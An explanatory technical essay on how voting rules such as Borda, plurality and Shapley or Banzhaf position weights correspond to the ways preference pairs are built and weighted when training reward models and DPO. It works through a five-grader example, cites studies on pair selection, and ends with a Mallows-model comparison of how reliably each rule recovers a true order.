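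In the best-of-set game, q reflects how the product will use the responses. If users will see a single response with no alternatives, a response's contribution is its own worth, which Borda measures. If the product will always pick from the full set, only the top response contributes anything. On the five-grader profile, B wins if q is below about 0.38 and A wins if it is above. The developer may have some idea of q from knowing the product, whereas most ways of choosing position weights offer no such practical basis.

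The Shapley value treats every q from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and averaging (1 − q)^(k − 1) over that range gives 1/k. The resulting rule is not geometric, so the order of the remaining responses can change when a developer removes a response that every grader ranked first. Suppose all five graders put a new response, E, at the top of their rankings and leave the rest as they were. A now has three second places and two fifth places, and B has one second place and four third places. Under Shapley, B leads A by 1/6 of a point with E included, but A leads B by 1/3 of a point without it. Under Banzhaf, A leads either way.

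All of this assumes that adjacent places are equally far apart in worth, and we can't check this from the rankings. If they aren't, we have to multiply each gap by the size of its step in worth. Suppose the steps are 1, 2 and 3 from the top down, so that third and fourth place are three times as far apart as first and second. The Shapley gaps are then 1 × 1, 2 × 1/2 and 3 × 1/3, which are all equal, and the rule is Borda. By choosing suitable worths, we can derive from the Shapley value any position weights that never increase from one place to the next, so the fact that weights come from the Shapley value is not much of an argument for using them.

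### Other games from the same ranking

The choice of game can matter more than the choice of semivalue. Suppose a set of responses is worth the number of pairs in which a member beats a non-member, summed over graders. When response i joins the set, the set gains i's wins against the responses still outside and loses the existing members' wins over i, because i is no longer outside.

Let q be the chance that another given response is already in the coalition when i joins. This chance is the same for every other response because a semivalue's weights depend only on coalition size. The value of i is therefore (1 − q) times its wins minus q times its losses. With n graders, each response has n(m − 1) comparisons in total, so the value of i equals its wins minus qn(m − 1). The number of wins is the Borda score, and qn(m − 1) is the same for every response, so every semivalue gives the Borda order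 in this game. On the five-grader profile, Shapley and Banzhaf both give A 1.5, B 3.5, C 0.5 and D −5.5.

Calvo, García and Gutiérrez studied another possibility, the *game of the alternatives*, which Laruelle and Merlin use. A set of responses is worth the share of graders who rank all its members above every other response. In a single ranking, only the top response, the top two, the top three and so on have any worth. Calvo and colleagues proved that positional rules correspond one to one with *least square values* in this game. This family of efficient values includes an adjusted version of every semivalue, which adds the same amount to each response's value so that the values sum to the worth of the full set.

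In the positional rule that corresponds to a semivalue, the gap between the weights for places k and k + 1 is pₖ₋₁ + pₖ, the sum of the semivalue's weights for coalitions of k − 1 and k players. Banzhaf weights all coalitions equally, so the gaps are equal and the rule is Borda. With four responses, the Shapley weights for coalitions of 0, 1, 2 and 3 players are 1/4, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/4, so the gaps are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3. Multiplying the gaps by 6 gives position weights of 5, 3, 2 and 0, and B beats A by 17 to 15 under these weights.

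So the Shapley value picks A in the best-of-set game and B in the other two. A developer who reports only that they combined the rankings by Shapley value hasn't said which rule they used.

Some positional rules do not come from any semivalue in the game of the alternatives. For example, a rule that gives one point to each of the top two responses out of four has a first gap of zero, which requires p₀ and p₁ to be zero. Its third gap is also zero, which requires p₂ and p₃ to be zero. All four weights would then be zero, which a semivalue does not allow. Laruelle and Merlin give the corresponding least square value as an example that no semivalue can produce.

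### Sets of acceptable responses

The best-known use of the Shapley value to combine judges' opinions doesn't need rankings. In *Shapley Ranking of Wines*, Ginsburgh and Zang (2013) propose that each judge at a wine tasting choose the wines that deserve a medal. Each judge has one vote, which the organiser divides equally among the wines they chose, so a judge who picks five wines gives each one fifth of a vote.

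The game behind this appears in *Approval voting and Shapley ranking* (Dehez and Ginsburgh, 2019). A set of candidates is worth the number of voters whose approved candidates all lie inside the set. A voter who approves k candidates therefore adds 1 to the worth of any set that contains all k and 0 to any other set. If candidates join the set one at a time, an approved candidate adds 1 only when it is the last of the k to arrive. This happens in 1/k of all orders, so the Shapley value divides the vote equally among the k candidates.

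Dehez and Ginsburgh interpret efficiency as "one person, one vote", because it makes the scores add up to the number of voters. Under Banzhaf, each of the k candidates a judge picked would get 1/2^(k − 1) of a vote, which is the chance that the other k − 1 are all present. A judge who picked five wines would then give out only 5/16 of a vote in total, while a judge who picked one would give out a full vote.

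Dehez and Ginsburgh prove that dividing votes equally is the only method that satisfies this condition and three others: names must not matter, a candidate whom nobody approves must get zero, and the scores from two groups of voters must add up when the groups merge. If we instead require the scores to add up to the number of approvals, we get ordinary approval voting, in which each approval counts as a full vote.

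The two methods can order candidates differently. In one of their examples, there are four candidates, and six voters approve the sets {1}, {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {3, 4}, {3, 4} and {2, 3, 4}. Candidate 1 comes last under approval voting, with two approvals against three or four for the others. When votes are divided, candidate 1 scores 1.5 because one of its supporters approved nobody else, and it comes second to candidate 3, which scores 1.83.

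Support for a third candidate can also reverse the order of two others. Suppose that two voters approve only candidate 1, two approve candidates 2 and 3, and one approves all three. Candidate 1 beats candidate 2 by 2.33 to 1.33. If the first two voters also approve candidate 3 and the next two stop approving it, the scores of candidates 1 and 2 swap, although no voter has changed their approval of either.

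The result depends on which responses each grader considers acceptable. If all five graders in the running example approve their top two responses, B gets 2.5 votes, A 1.5 and C 1. If graders 1 to 3 approve only A, while graders 4 and 5 approve B and C, A gets 3 votes and B and C get 1 each. The rankings are the same in both cases, but the approvals also show whether graders 1 to 3 consider B acceptable.

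With the Shapley method, wine judges only have to choose the worthy wines, which is easier than ranking or scoring all of them. In *Ranking wines using the Shapley value*, Ginsburgh and Zang (2013) start from a study by Robert Hodgson, who found almost no agreement between 13 wine competitions in California. They suggest that the rating method may be at fault rather than the judges. That is possible, but dividing votes equally can't create agreement that isn't in the judgements. They also say that experiments are needed to compare the method with ranking and scoring.

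### Games built from majorities

All the games described so far can fail to rank a Condorcet winner first. Kondratev and Mazalov (2015), in *The Ranking Problem of Alternatives as a Cooperative Game*, avoid this by basing the game on majority votes. Each coalition competes with the candidates outside it. Each side nominates one candidate, possibly at random, and the coalition's worth is its chance of winning a majority vote between the two nominees when both sides choose optimally. A tied vote counts as half a win.

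If there is a Condorcet winner, any coalition that includes it can nominate it and win, and every other coalition loses. The Condorcet winner therefore has a Shapley value of 1 and everyone else has 0. Kondratev and Mazalov apply this to the 2010 Formula One season, which Sebastian Vettel won with 256 points to Fernando Alonso's 252. Alonso finished ahead of Vettel in 11 of the 19 races, and ahead of each of the other three leading drivers in 10 or 11. In their game, Alonso has a Shapley value of 1 and the other four drivers have 0, while a Borda count among the five puts Vettel ahead of Alonso by 43 to 42.

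On the five-grader profile, this game gives A a value of 1 and leaves B, C and D tied at 0. That's enough to choose the preferred response in a preference pair but not the rejected one. One of Kondratev and Mazalov's variants breaks the tie by counting how many members of a coalition beat every outsider by majority. The Shapley values for the profile are then 2.083 for A, 1.083 for B, 0.583 for C and 0.25 for D.

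These numbers equal the Shapley weights in the best-of-set game. The majorities form an order, so the members that beat every outsider are those above the highest-placed outsider. The worth of a coalition is therefore 4 minus the best-of-set worth of the responses outside it. Replacing each coalition's worth with the total minus the outsiders' worth doesn't change the Shapley values. The variant in effect treats the majority order as a single grader's ranking, so it keeps A first but ignores how narrow A's wins are.

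Small changes to the game can undo this. In another variant, each member of a coalition contributes the number of votes it gets against its toughest opponent outside the coalition, or all the votes if there is no such opponent. B then beats A by 6.75 to 6.58, because the size of each majority counts again. Kondratev and Mazalov prove that this variant doesn't always put a Condorcet winner first.

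A third variant does put Condorcet winners first but can rank the other candidates strangely. It uses the same nominations as the original game but counts the votes for the coalition's nominee. Suppose that 99 voters rank a, b, c and one ranks c, a, b. The Shapley values are 99 for a, 0 for b and 1 for c, so c finishes above b even though 99% of the voters prefer b to c. This happens because every voter prefers a to b, so adding b to a coalition never increases its votes. A developer who used this game to find the worst response would wrongly reject b instead of c.

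### Ranking individuals from judgements of groups

The *social ranking problem* is how to rank individuals using judgments about groups of them. For example, a grader might compare two short lists of responses instead of comparing the responses one by one. Several papers in 2026 proposed versions of the Borda count for this problem.

Suzuki, Moretti and Ruellé (2026), in *Consistency, unanimity, and the Borda rule in social ranking*, score individuals using groups sorted into classes from best to worst. Each group gets one point for every class below its own, and each individual gets the total points of their groups. Their example is a set of papers in three journals, where a paper gets 2 points in the top journal, 1 in the middle and 0 in the lowest. Alice and Bob have two joint papers in the top journal and one in the middle, and Bob has another in the top journal with Charlie. Charlie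 also has a solo paper in the middle journal, and all three have work in the lowest. Bob gets 7 points, Alice 5 and Charlie 3.

Alice overtakes Bob if each paper's score is instead the number of papers in lower journals minus the number in higher ones, because a paper in the lowest journal then has a negative score, and Bob has three such papers and Alice has one. Suzuki and colleagues argue for counting classes, partly because the results from two sets of groups then agree with the result from the sets combined, provided that both sets have the same number of classes.

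They also prove that this rule gives the same order as the Banzhaf value of a game in which each group is worth its total points. The explanation lies in a formula that Bubboloni and Moretti (2026), in *Comparison games and ranking of players*, set out for any semivalue. The difference between the values of players i and j is

Σ (pₜ + pₜ₊₁) × [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j})],

where the sum runs over all coalitions T that contain neither i nor j, and t is the size of T. Groups that contain both players cancel out, so the order depends only on groups that contain one of the two. Under Banzhaf, all the weights in this sum are equal. To rank players by Banzhaf value, one can therefore just add up the worths of all the groups each player belongs to, without working out any marginal contributions.

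Ruellé, Moretti and Öztürk (2026), in *A Ceteris Paribus Borda Solution to the Social Ranking Problem*, score individuals using only comparisons between groups that differ by one member. If {2, 3, 4} ranks above {1, 3, 4}, the pair {3, 4} acts as a voter who prefers 2 to 1. An individual's score is the number of such comparisons it wins minus the number it loses. Their example ranks the groups {2, 3, 4}, then {2, 6, 8}, then {1, 3, 4}, then {6, 3, 4} and {8, 3, 4} tied, and then {1, 6, 8}. The voters are {3, 4} and {6, 8}. The scores are 4 for individual 2, 0 for individual 1, and −2 each for 6 and 8.

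This keeps the influence of strong teammates out of the scores, but it discards a lot of information. Individuals 3 and 4 score 0, the same as individual 1, because no two groups in the example differ only by swapping one of them for someone else. When there are few groups, an individual can score 0 either because their wins and losses balance or because they were never compared with anyone.

Bubboloni and Moretti drop the need for an order of groups. Their method takes any collection of comparisons between pairs of groups and gives each group a worth based on how it did in them. In their example, five teachers think that student 1 works better than students 2 and 3 together, and three think the opposite. One teacher thinks that 2 and 3 together work better than 1 and 2. A student's Banzhaf value is the number of opinions that favour a group with that student over a group without, minus the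 number that favour the reverse, all divided by two. Student 1 gets (5 − 3 − 1)/2 = 0.5, student 3 gets (3 + 1 − 5)/2 = −0.5, and student 2 gets (3 − 5)/2 = −1. The last teacher's opinion doesn't affect student 2's value because student 2 is in both groups.

The Shapley value can also use comparisons in which the player is in both groups or in neither. In this example it gives the same order, with 0.83 for student 1, −0.17 for student 3 and −0.67 for student 2.

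### How far semivalues can disagree

With three players, Shapley and Banzhaf always give the same order, but with more players the two orders can be exact opposites (Saari and Sieberg 1999, *Some Surprising Properties of Power Indices*). Bubboloni and Moretti's formula explains both results. With three players, the Shapley weights pₛ are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3, so groups of one and groups of two both have a weight of 1/2 in the comparison between two players. Shapley therefore treats all group sizes alike, as Banzhaf does. With four players, the comparison weights are 1/3 for single players, 1/6 for pairs and 1/3 for groups of three, so a pair counts half as much as a single player or a group of three.

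It is easy to build a reversal from this. Suppose that players 1, 2, 3 and 4 are worth 16, 12, 8 and 4 alone, but those who are good alone do badly in pairs:

| Pair | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 2 and 4 | 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth | 25 | 28 | 31 | 31 | 34 | 37 |

Every group of three is worth 60, and all four players together are worth 100. For players 1 to 4 in turn, the worths of the groups of up to three that include the player add up to 280, 282, 284 and 286, so the Banzhaf order is 4, 3, 2, 1. If we count pairs at half their worth, the totals become 238, 237, 236 and 235, and the Shapley order is 1, 2, 3, 4.

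Laruelle and Merlin prove that such reversals are possible for any two semivalues that weight group sizes in different proportions, even in games where players never do worse by cooperating. They also show that a single four-player game can produce up to 18 of the 24 possible strict orders as the weights on group sizes vary. For m players the maximum is m! − (m − 1)!, which is about 1.2 trillion when m is 15. This fits Saari and Sieberg's finding that some 15-player game has over a trillion different orders.

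These results show what can happen, but neither paper's main results indicate how often it does. Laruelle and Merlin acknowledge that their reversals come from games in which the players are nearly equal, as in the example above, where the Shapley values range only from 24.5 to 25.5. If four responses are that close, a developer probably shouldn't build a preference pair from them under any rule. In a weighted vote, where each player has a number of votes and a coalition wins if it reaches a quota, semivalues don't disagree at all, because none of them puts a player with fewer votes ahead of one with more.

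Laruelle and Merlin also show that all semivalues produce the same order if every group size on its own produces that order. A similar test for position weights requires only a count of how many graders put each response in their top one, top two and top three. If one response does at least as well as another on every count, no positional rule can put it behind. In the five-grader profile, the counts are 3, 3 and 3 for A; 1, 5 and 5 for B; 1, 2 and 5 for C; and 0, 0 and 2 for D. D therefore never finishes ahead of any other response, and C never finishes ahead of B. Only A's position relative to B and C depends on the weights, so a developer could use B as the preferred response and D as the rejected one without choosing between Borda, Shapley and Banzhaf.

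## How preference datasets weight the top-ranked response

Developers who train on rankings choose which pairs to take from each ranking and which loss function to minimise. Together these choices determine how much first place counts, though developers rarely set out to choose a voting rule.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

A reward model gives each response i a score sᵢ. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that response i beats response j is σ(sᵢ − sⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The chance is 1/2 when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as i's lead grows. For each pair in which a grader preferred i to j, the training loss is

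−log σ(sᵢ − sⱼ).

This is small if the preferred response already has a much higher score, and large if the rejected response has the higher score. The model assumes that each response has one underlying strength and that graders' choices are noisy reflections of it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the model a useful approximation that often works well in practice.

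DPO uses the same loss without a separate reward model. A response's score is β log(π/π₀), where π is the probability the model in training assigns to the response, π₀ is the probability a frozen copy from before training assigns to it, and β is a constant. The score therefore rises as training makes the response more likely.

With A's score set to 0, the best fit to all thirty pairs from the five-grader profile gives B a score of 0.49, C −0.23 and D −1.82. The model predicts that B beats A 62% of the time, although 60% of the graders prefer A. As under the Borda count, B's large wins over C and D outweigh its narrow loss to A.

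### When the Borda result holds

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that reward learning follows the Borda count even when graders differ in ways that the data don't record. *Hidden context* is the paper's term for anything that affects a grader's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the grader's identity, the instructions they followed or a lapse of attention. A response's Borda count is then its average chance of being preferred to another response, across all hidden contexts. Specifically, the scores with the smallest Bradley–Terry loss rank the responses by Borda count. This also holds with a penalty on large scores, which guarantees that a best fit exists even if some response never loses.

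Halpern and colleagues trace the central identity back to Zermelo and to Bradley and Terry, who assumed that the Bradley–Terry model had generated the data. The RLHF version drops that assumption, so it covers graders who want different things.

The theorem requires unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can give every response any score, and an equal chance of comparing each pair of responses. Real training meets none of these conditions. Comparisons are sparse, so the reward model has to generalise from other prompts and from a small group of graders.

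Real reward models can't score each response independently either, because the same parameters produce all the scores. Halpern and colleagues describe a result of Ge and colleagues for reward models that take a weighted sum of fixed features. The best-fitting model can score one response above another even though every grader prefers the second. Correcting this pair would worsen the fit on comparisons that matter more to the total loss. The Borda count never reverses a unanimous preference, so this failure comes from the model's limits rather than the voting rule.

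Uneven sampling matters most here, because developers control it. Halpern and colleagues give a version of the theorem that allows some uneven sampling. If both responses in each pair are drawn independently from the same distribution, the model orders responses by their chance of beating a fresh draw. Opponents that are drawn more often therefore have more effect on the order. On the five-grader profile, if all four responses are equally likely and a response drawn against itself counts as half a win, B scores 0.675 and A scores 0.575. If A and B are each four times as likely as C and D, A scores 0.56 and B scores 0.54, even though no grader's ranking has changed.

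A small change in how often each response is sampled can change which one DPO ranks highest. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user and three responses. One type values the responses at 6, 1 and 4, and the other at 3, 9 and 4, so the second response has the highest average value. DPO ranks the second response highest if the third makes up 2% of the samples, but ranks the first above it if the third makes up 4%. More data doesn't help, because the result assumes unlimited comparisons.

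Shirali and colleagues also tested this on a Pew Research Center survey in which 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They treated the four answers as responses and estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and people with neither leaning valued each one. With even sampling, the Borda count ranked the third answer first, although it was every group's second or third preference. "Not at all likely" had the highest average value. A modest change in the sampling distribution changed the Borda winner. They picked this question as an illustration, so it shows that real opinions can produce the effect but not how often they do.

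If the two responses in a pair aren't independent draws, the reward model's ranking may not match any Borda count. Suppose a developer compares A with each of B, C and D but never compares those three with one another, as might happen if A came from an existing model and the others from candidates to replace it. Each of the three loses to A by three to two, so the reward model gives them equal scores, even though all five graders prefer both B and C to D. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures the damage by *distortion*, which is roughly the worst-case ratio of the average benefit users would get from the best possible model to the average benefit they get from the trained one. For RLHF, this ratio has no upper limit if the pairs aren't independent draws.

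Filters also make sampling uneven. LLM-jp-4's preference data excludes any pair in which one response is more than 1.5 times as long as the other, so that the model doesn't learn to favour length. This is sensible, but unusually long or short responses take part in fewer comparisons as a result.

### The position weights of each construction

Many developers don't use all the pairs in a ranking. We can find the position weights this implies from the first training step. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, each pair raises the preferred response's score in proportion to 1 − p and lowers the rejected one's by the same amount, where p is the predicted probability of the grader's choice. When all scores are equal, p is 1/2 for every pair, so the total change in a response's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses in the pairs used.

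In DPO, the scores are all equal at the start of training because the model is identical to its frozen copy. The weights below describe the push on each response's score. How much the score actually changes also depends on the parameters that responses share, since making one response more likely tends to make similar ones more likely.

If the developer uses all six pairs from a ranking of four responses, the top response wins three comparisons, the next wins two and loses one, and so on. Subtracting losses from wins gives weights of 3, 1, −1 and −3, which are equally spaced, as in the Borda rule. If the developer pairs the best response with one of the others at random, the best always wins, and each of the others has a one-in-three chance of losing. The average weights are then 1, −1/3, −1/3 and −1/3, which are equivalent to plurality. Pairing only the best with the worst gives 1, 0, 0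 and −1, the best-minus-worst rule.

The *Plackett–Luce* loss uses the whole ranking at once. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the grader picks the best of four responses, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two. At each choice, a response's chance is proportional to eˢ, where s is its score, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the chance of the whole ranking. The picked response gets a push of 1 minus its chance, and every response passed over gets a downward push equal to its chance. If all scores are equal, the chances at the three choices are 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2, which gives these weights:

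- First place: 1 − 1/4 = 0.75
- Second place: −1/4 + (1 − 1/3) = 0.42
- Third place: −1/4 − 1/3 + (1 − 1/2) = −0.08
- Fourth place: −1/4 − 1/3 − 1/2 = −1.08

The largest step between places in this loss is at the bottom, even though the loss builds the ranking from the top. From first place to last, the steps are 1/3, 1/2 and 1. The last-placed response is passed over at every choice, and its chance of being picked grows as fewer responses remain, so each rejection penalizes it more than the one before.

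| Training data from each ranking | Weights | Top-heaviness | Order on the five-grader profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six pairs | 3, 1, −1, −3 | 0.33 | B, A, C, D |
| Best against a random other | 1, −1/3, −1/3, −1/3 | 1 | A, then B and C tied, then D |
| Best against worst | 1, 0, 0, −1 | 0.5 | A, B and C tied, then D |
| Plackett–Luce | 0.75, 0.42, −0.08, −1.08 | 0.18 | B, C, A, D |

A finishes first, second, third or in a three-way tie, depending on a choice many developers would consider a detail of data preparation. A does worst under Plackett–Luce because two graders put it last, and that loss penalises last place most heavily.

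The Plackett–Luce steps are those of the Shapley value in the best-of-set game, in reverse order. A developer could therefore get Shapley weights by reading each ranking from the bottom up, as if the grader had picked the worst response first, then the worst of the rest. This makes the weights on the first step 1.08, 0.08, −0.42 and −0.75, the Shapley weights minus 1, and puts A first on the profile.

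### How the weights shift during training

These weights apply only at the first training step. As training continues, p approaches 1 on pairs the model already orders correctly, so those pairs contribute less to the gradient, while pairs it orders wrongly contribute more. The effective weights then depend on the other graders' rankings.

On the five-grader profile, training on best-against-worst pairs puts A behind B and C, even though three of the five graders rank A first. Graders 1 to 3 each submit A over D, grader 4 submits B over A, and grader 5 submits C over A. The first step raises A, B and C equally. The model now favours A over D, so those three pairs push less, while the two pairs against A push as hard as before. If each step moves every score by its total push, the scores after two steps are 1 for B and C, −0.14 for A and −1.86 for D. More training widens A's gap with B and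 C, because no pair in the data favours A over either of them.

The other constructions are more stable on this profile. With all six pairs, both the first step and the best fit give the Borda order. When the developer pairs the best response with another chosen at random, any two responses are expected to beat each other in proportion to their numbers of first-place rankings. A has three and B has one, so A is expected to beat B three times as often as it loses to B. The Bradley–Terry model can match these ratios exactly, so the best fit also gives the plurality order. The best Plackett–Luce fit keeps the order B, C, A, D.

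Few developers train until the fit is perfect, because the model would start to memorise its data. In practice, the weights therefore lie between those of the first step and those of the best fit, and they depend on the learning rate and length of training as well as on the pairs.

### Pairs in real datasets

InstructGPT's developers trained on every pair in each ranking, so they in effect used Borda weights. Under Borda, the top-ranked response gets a smaller share of a grader's total weight as the ranking gets longer, so its share was smaller when a grader ranked nine responses than when they ranked four.

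Later datasets moved towards a single pair per prompt. UltraFeedback, a public dataset widely used for DPO, originally had four scored responses per prompt. Hugging Face's binarised version keeps the highest-scoring response and draws the rejected one at random from the other three, which is the plurality construction.

Developers who sample new responses from their own model often pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one instead. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, describe this as the conventional method, usually with five samples. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* uses the same method but adds a rule for ties. When several responses share the lowest score, the developers may keep two of them as rejected responses. The chosen response then appears in two pairs, which can double its weight.

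Some methods can't be described by a set of position weights. *DCRM* (2025) proposes a measure of how good a pair of responses is and selects the highest-scoring pair from all possible pairs. The preferred response need not be the top-ranked one, and a response's chance of selection depends on which others are available as well as on its rank.

None of these pipelines uses Shapley or Banzhaf position weights. A developer who wanted to use them would need to keep the full rankings, because a dataset with one pair per prompt omits the other responses' ranks.

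### Experiments on the chosen and rejected responses

Two studies from 2025 varied how preference pairs were constructed. Both scored responses with a reward model, so they compare ways of using one judge's ranking and don't test disagreement between graders.

Xiao and colleagues first tested the conventional method with more samples. They drew between 5 and 200 responses per prompt from four models based on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and trained each model with DPO on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses. The results fluctuated or declined as the number of samples grew, even though the best of 200 responses should be better than the best of five.

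To find out why, they described the scores for each prompt by their mean μ and standard deviation σ and picked seven responses: the lowest, the highest, and those closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. Seven responses form 21 pairs, so they trained 21 versions of each of the four models. They tested these versions on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 questions on which a judge model compares each answer with a baseline's. The figures below are length-corrected win rates.

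Pairing μ + 2σ with μ − 2σ worked best in most cases. It gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a win rate of 48.18%, about 3 points above the conventional method. Pairing μ + 2σ with μ + σ gave only 34.63%, presumably because the two responses were too similar for the model to learn much from them. Pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest gave the lowest training loss but did worse on the benchmark, which Xiao and colleagues take as a possible sign of overfitting.

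A rejected response at μ − 2σ still ranks near the bottom, since only four or five of 200 responses score lower if scores follow a normal distribution. For practical use, Xiao and colleagues recommend a simpler rule: choose the best of all the samples and reject the worst of a random five. The worst of five is on average only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, so this rule tends to reject higher-scoring responses than the μ − 2σ rule, which did best in the experiment. They report that performance under the simpler rule improves with the number of samples, up to a point.

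Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* whether the preferred or the rejected response matters more. They sorted responses into five quality tiers and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different combinations of them. The model scored 12.7 on AlpacaEval 2 before training. After training on 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, its scores were as follows.

| Preferred response | Rejected response | Win rate (%) |
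|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 |

Changing the preferred response moved the result by 10.7 points, while changing the rejected one moved it by 2.9. On a smaller dataset, Open Assistant 2, the ranges were 5.7 and 1.7 points respectively. Scores did not always rise as the preferred response improved, although Pan and colleagues describe a steady rise on every benchmark. On UltraFeedback, for example, the scores on a test of school mathematics were 79.3, 78.6, 79.5 and 80.4.

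A better preferred response also widens the gap between the two responses, so Pan and colleagues separated the two effects. Improving the preferred response while keeping the gap about the same raised the win rate by 7.1 to 8.7 points, while widening the gap with the same preferred response raised it by 0.8 to 1.4 points.

Their theoretical explanation assumes that preferred and rejected responses are drawn independently, with probabilities P and R for a given response. Minimising the DPO loss then multiplies that response's original probability by (P/R) to the power 1/β. If good responses rarely appear among the rejected ones, it makes little difference which bad responses do. Pan and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Khaki and colleagues, in which pairing the best response with the worst worked about as well on several tasks as pairing it with another chosen at random.

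In Xiao and colleagues' experiment, using a rejected response close to the preferred one lowered the result by more than 13 points, while the nearest equivalent in Pan and colleagues' study lowered it by 2.9. This may be because Xiao and colleagues sampled every response from the model they were training, whereas Pan and colleagues used several models, whose responses probably differed more even when their scores were close.

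The results suggest that a developer with several graders should give most attention to choosing the preferred response. On the five-grader profile, every construction in the table of position weights puts D last, but the constructions differ in how they rank A and B. The experiments can't settle which ranking is right, because they define quality by one reward model's score, and the graders disagree about which of the two responses is better.

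### The argument over the Borda result

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that reward learning orders responses by their average value if every response's value varies between contexts in the same random way. This is reassuring when graders differ only by error, because a developer would want that ordering. The five-grader profile doesn't meet the theorem's condition, because opinions of A vary far more than opinions of B.

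When the variation differs between responses, the order can go against both the majority and the average. In one of their examples, response a is worth 10 to 60% of people and 0 to the rest, response b is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the other 10%, and response c is worth 2 to everybody. A 60% majority prefers a to each rival, and a has the highest average value, at 6 against 2.8 for b. But b has the higher Borda count, at 0.6 against 0.57 for a. There is a case for choosing b, since a is worth nothing to 40% of people.

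Borda count favours broadly acceptable responses, but this doesn't reliably protect minorities, because comparisons don't record how strong a preference is. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an aid programme for low-income students. Training on their comparisons teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less often. This saves most users a small inconvenience but may leave the others without information they need to afford college.

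DPO can also favour a compromise that only a minority of graders prefer. Shirali and colleagues describe three equally large groups who judge summaries. One strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium-length ones. DPO favours the medium-length summaries, although the long and short ones both have a higher average value.

Still, replacing Borda with another way of processing the same comparisons wouldn't solve this. Suppose one response is worth 0 to every grader. A second is worth either 3 to half the graders and −1 to the others, or 1 to half and −3 to the others. The comparisons split evenly in both cases, but the second response's average value is 1 in one case, above the first response's, and −1 in the other, below it. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this example to prove that no method can always recover the order of average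 values from comparisons alone. They also warn that giving more weight to extreme preferences could let a small group with the most extreme views decide what the model does.

Shirali and colleagues show that a developer can partly correct DPO if each comparison comes with another by the same person. Keeping complete rankings also leaves more rules available. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda is the only positional rule that a developer can compute from the share of graders who prefer one response to the other in each pair. Suppose that one grader ranks three responses b, a, c and another ranks them c, a, b. Every pair is tied, as it would be if the rankings were a, b, c and c, b, a. But a has no first places in the first case and one in the second, so a developer can't compute plurality scores from these shares.

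A developer can also train the reward model to indicate disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues' *distributional preference learning* gives each response a range of possible values instead of one score. They tested it on a dataset in which half the comparisons were based on helpfulness and half on harmlessness, with no record of which was which. So that the prompts wouldn't reveal which standard applied, they had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data by the opposite standard.

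They then tested each reward model on 187 pairs of responses to prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, each pair containing one safe and one harmful response. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful response in 52.4% of pairs after training only on helpfulness, in 3.7% after training only on harmlessness, and in 25.1% after training on both. One version of their method preferred the harmful response in 13.4% of pairs when they scored each response near the bottom of its estimated range, but in 32.1% when they used the middle of the range, so the improvement came from the cautious scoring. With that cautious scoring, its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2%, against 68.2% for the ordinary model trained on both.

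## How reliably each rule recovers a true order

A rule can be reliable in two senses. If graders disagree only because they make mistakes, the responses have a true order, and a reliable rule usually recovers it. A rule is also reliable if it would give much the same order with a new panel of graders, and this sense applies even when there is no true order. A rule that always ranked responses from shortest to longest would be perfectly reliable in the second sense but would often fail to recover the true order.

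### The Mallows model

Testing whether a rule recovers the true order requires a model of how graders make mistakes. The standard one is the Mallows model, which goes back to Condorcet. In this model, a grader compares every pair of responses and gets each comparison right with probability p > 1/2. If the comparisons form a cycle, the grader starts again. The probability of a ranking is then proportional to φᵈ, where d is the number of pairs it gets wrong and φ = (1 − p)/p. A grader is almost always right when φ is near 0 and is almost guessing when φ is near 1.

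Take three responses whose true order is X, Y, Z, and let φ be 0.7.

| Ranking | Pairs wrong | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 0 | 0.269 |
| X, Z, Y | 1 | 0.188 |
| Y, X, Z | 1 | 0.188 |
| Y, Z, X | 2 | 0.132 |
| Z, X, Y | 2 | 0.132 |
| Z, Y, X | 3 | 0.092 |

Under Borda, a grader gives X 0.233 more points than Y on average, with a standard deviation of 1.38. The ratio of the two, 0.169, measures how clearly one grader's ranking separates the responses. With n graders, the mean gap is n times as large but its standard deviation is only √n times as large, so the ratio grows by a factor of √n. The number of graders needed for a given level of confidence is therefore inversely proportional to the square of the one-grader ratio. The last two columns of the table below give the approximate number needed for a 95% chance of ordering each pair correctly.

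| Rule | Ratio, X and Y | Ratio, Y and Z | Graders, X and Y | Graders, Y and Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 0.169 | 0.169 | 95 | 95 |
| Shapley or Banzhaf weights | 0.169 | 0.162 | 95 | 103 |
| Plurality | 0.157 | 0.131 | 109 | 157 |

The Shapley and Banzhaf weights from the best-of-set game are equivalent for three responses. Plurality needs about 15% more graders than Borda to separate the top two responses and about 65% more to separate the lower two, Y and Z. Plurality counts only first places, so the 46% of rankings that put X first don't help it separate Y and Z.

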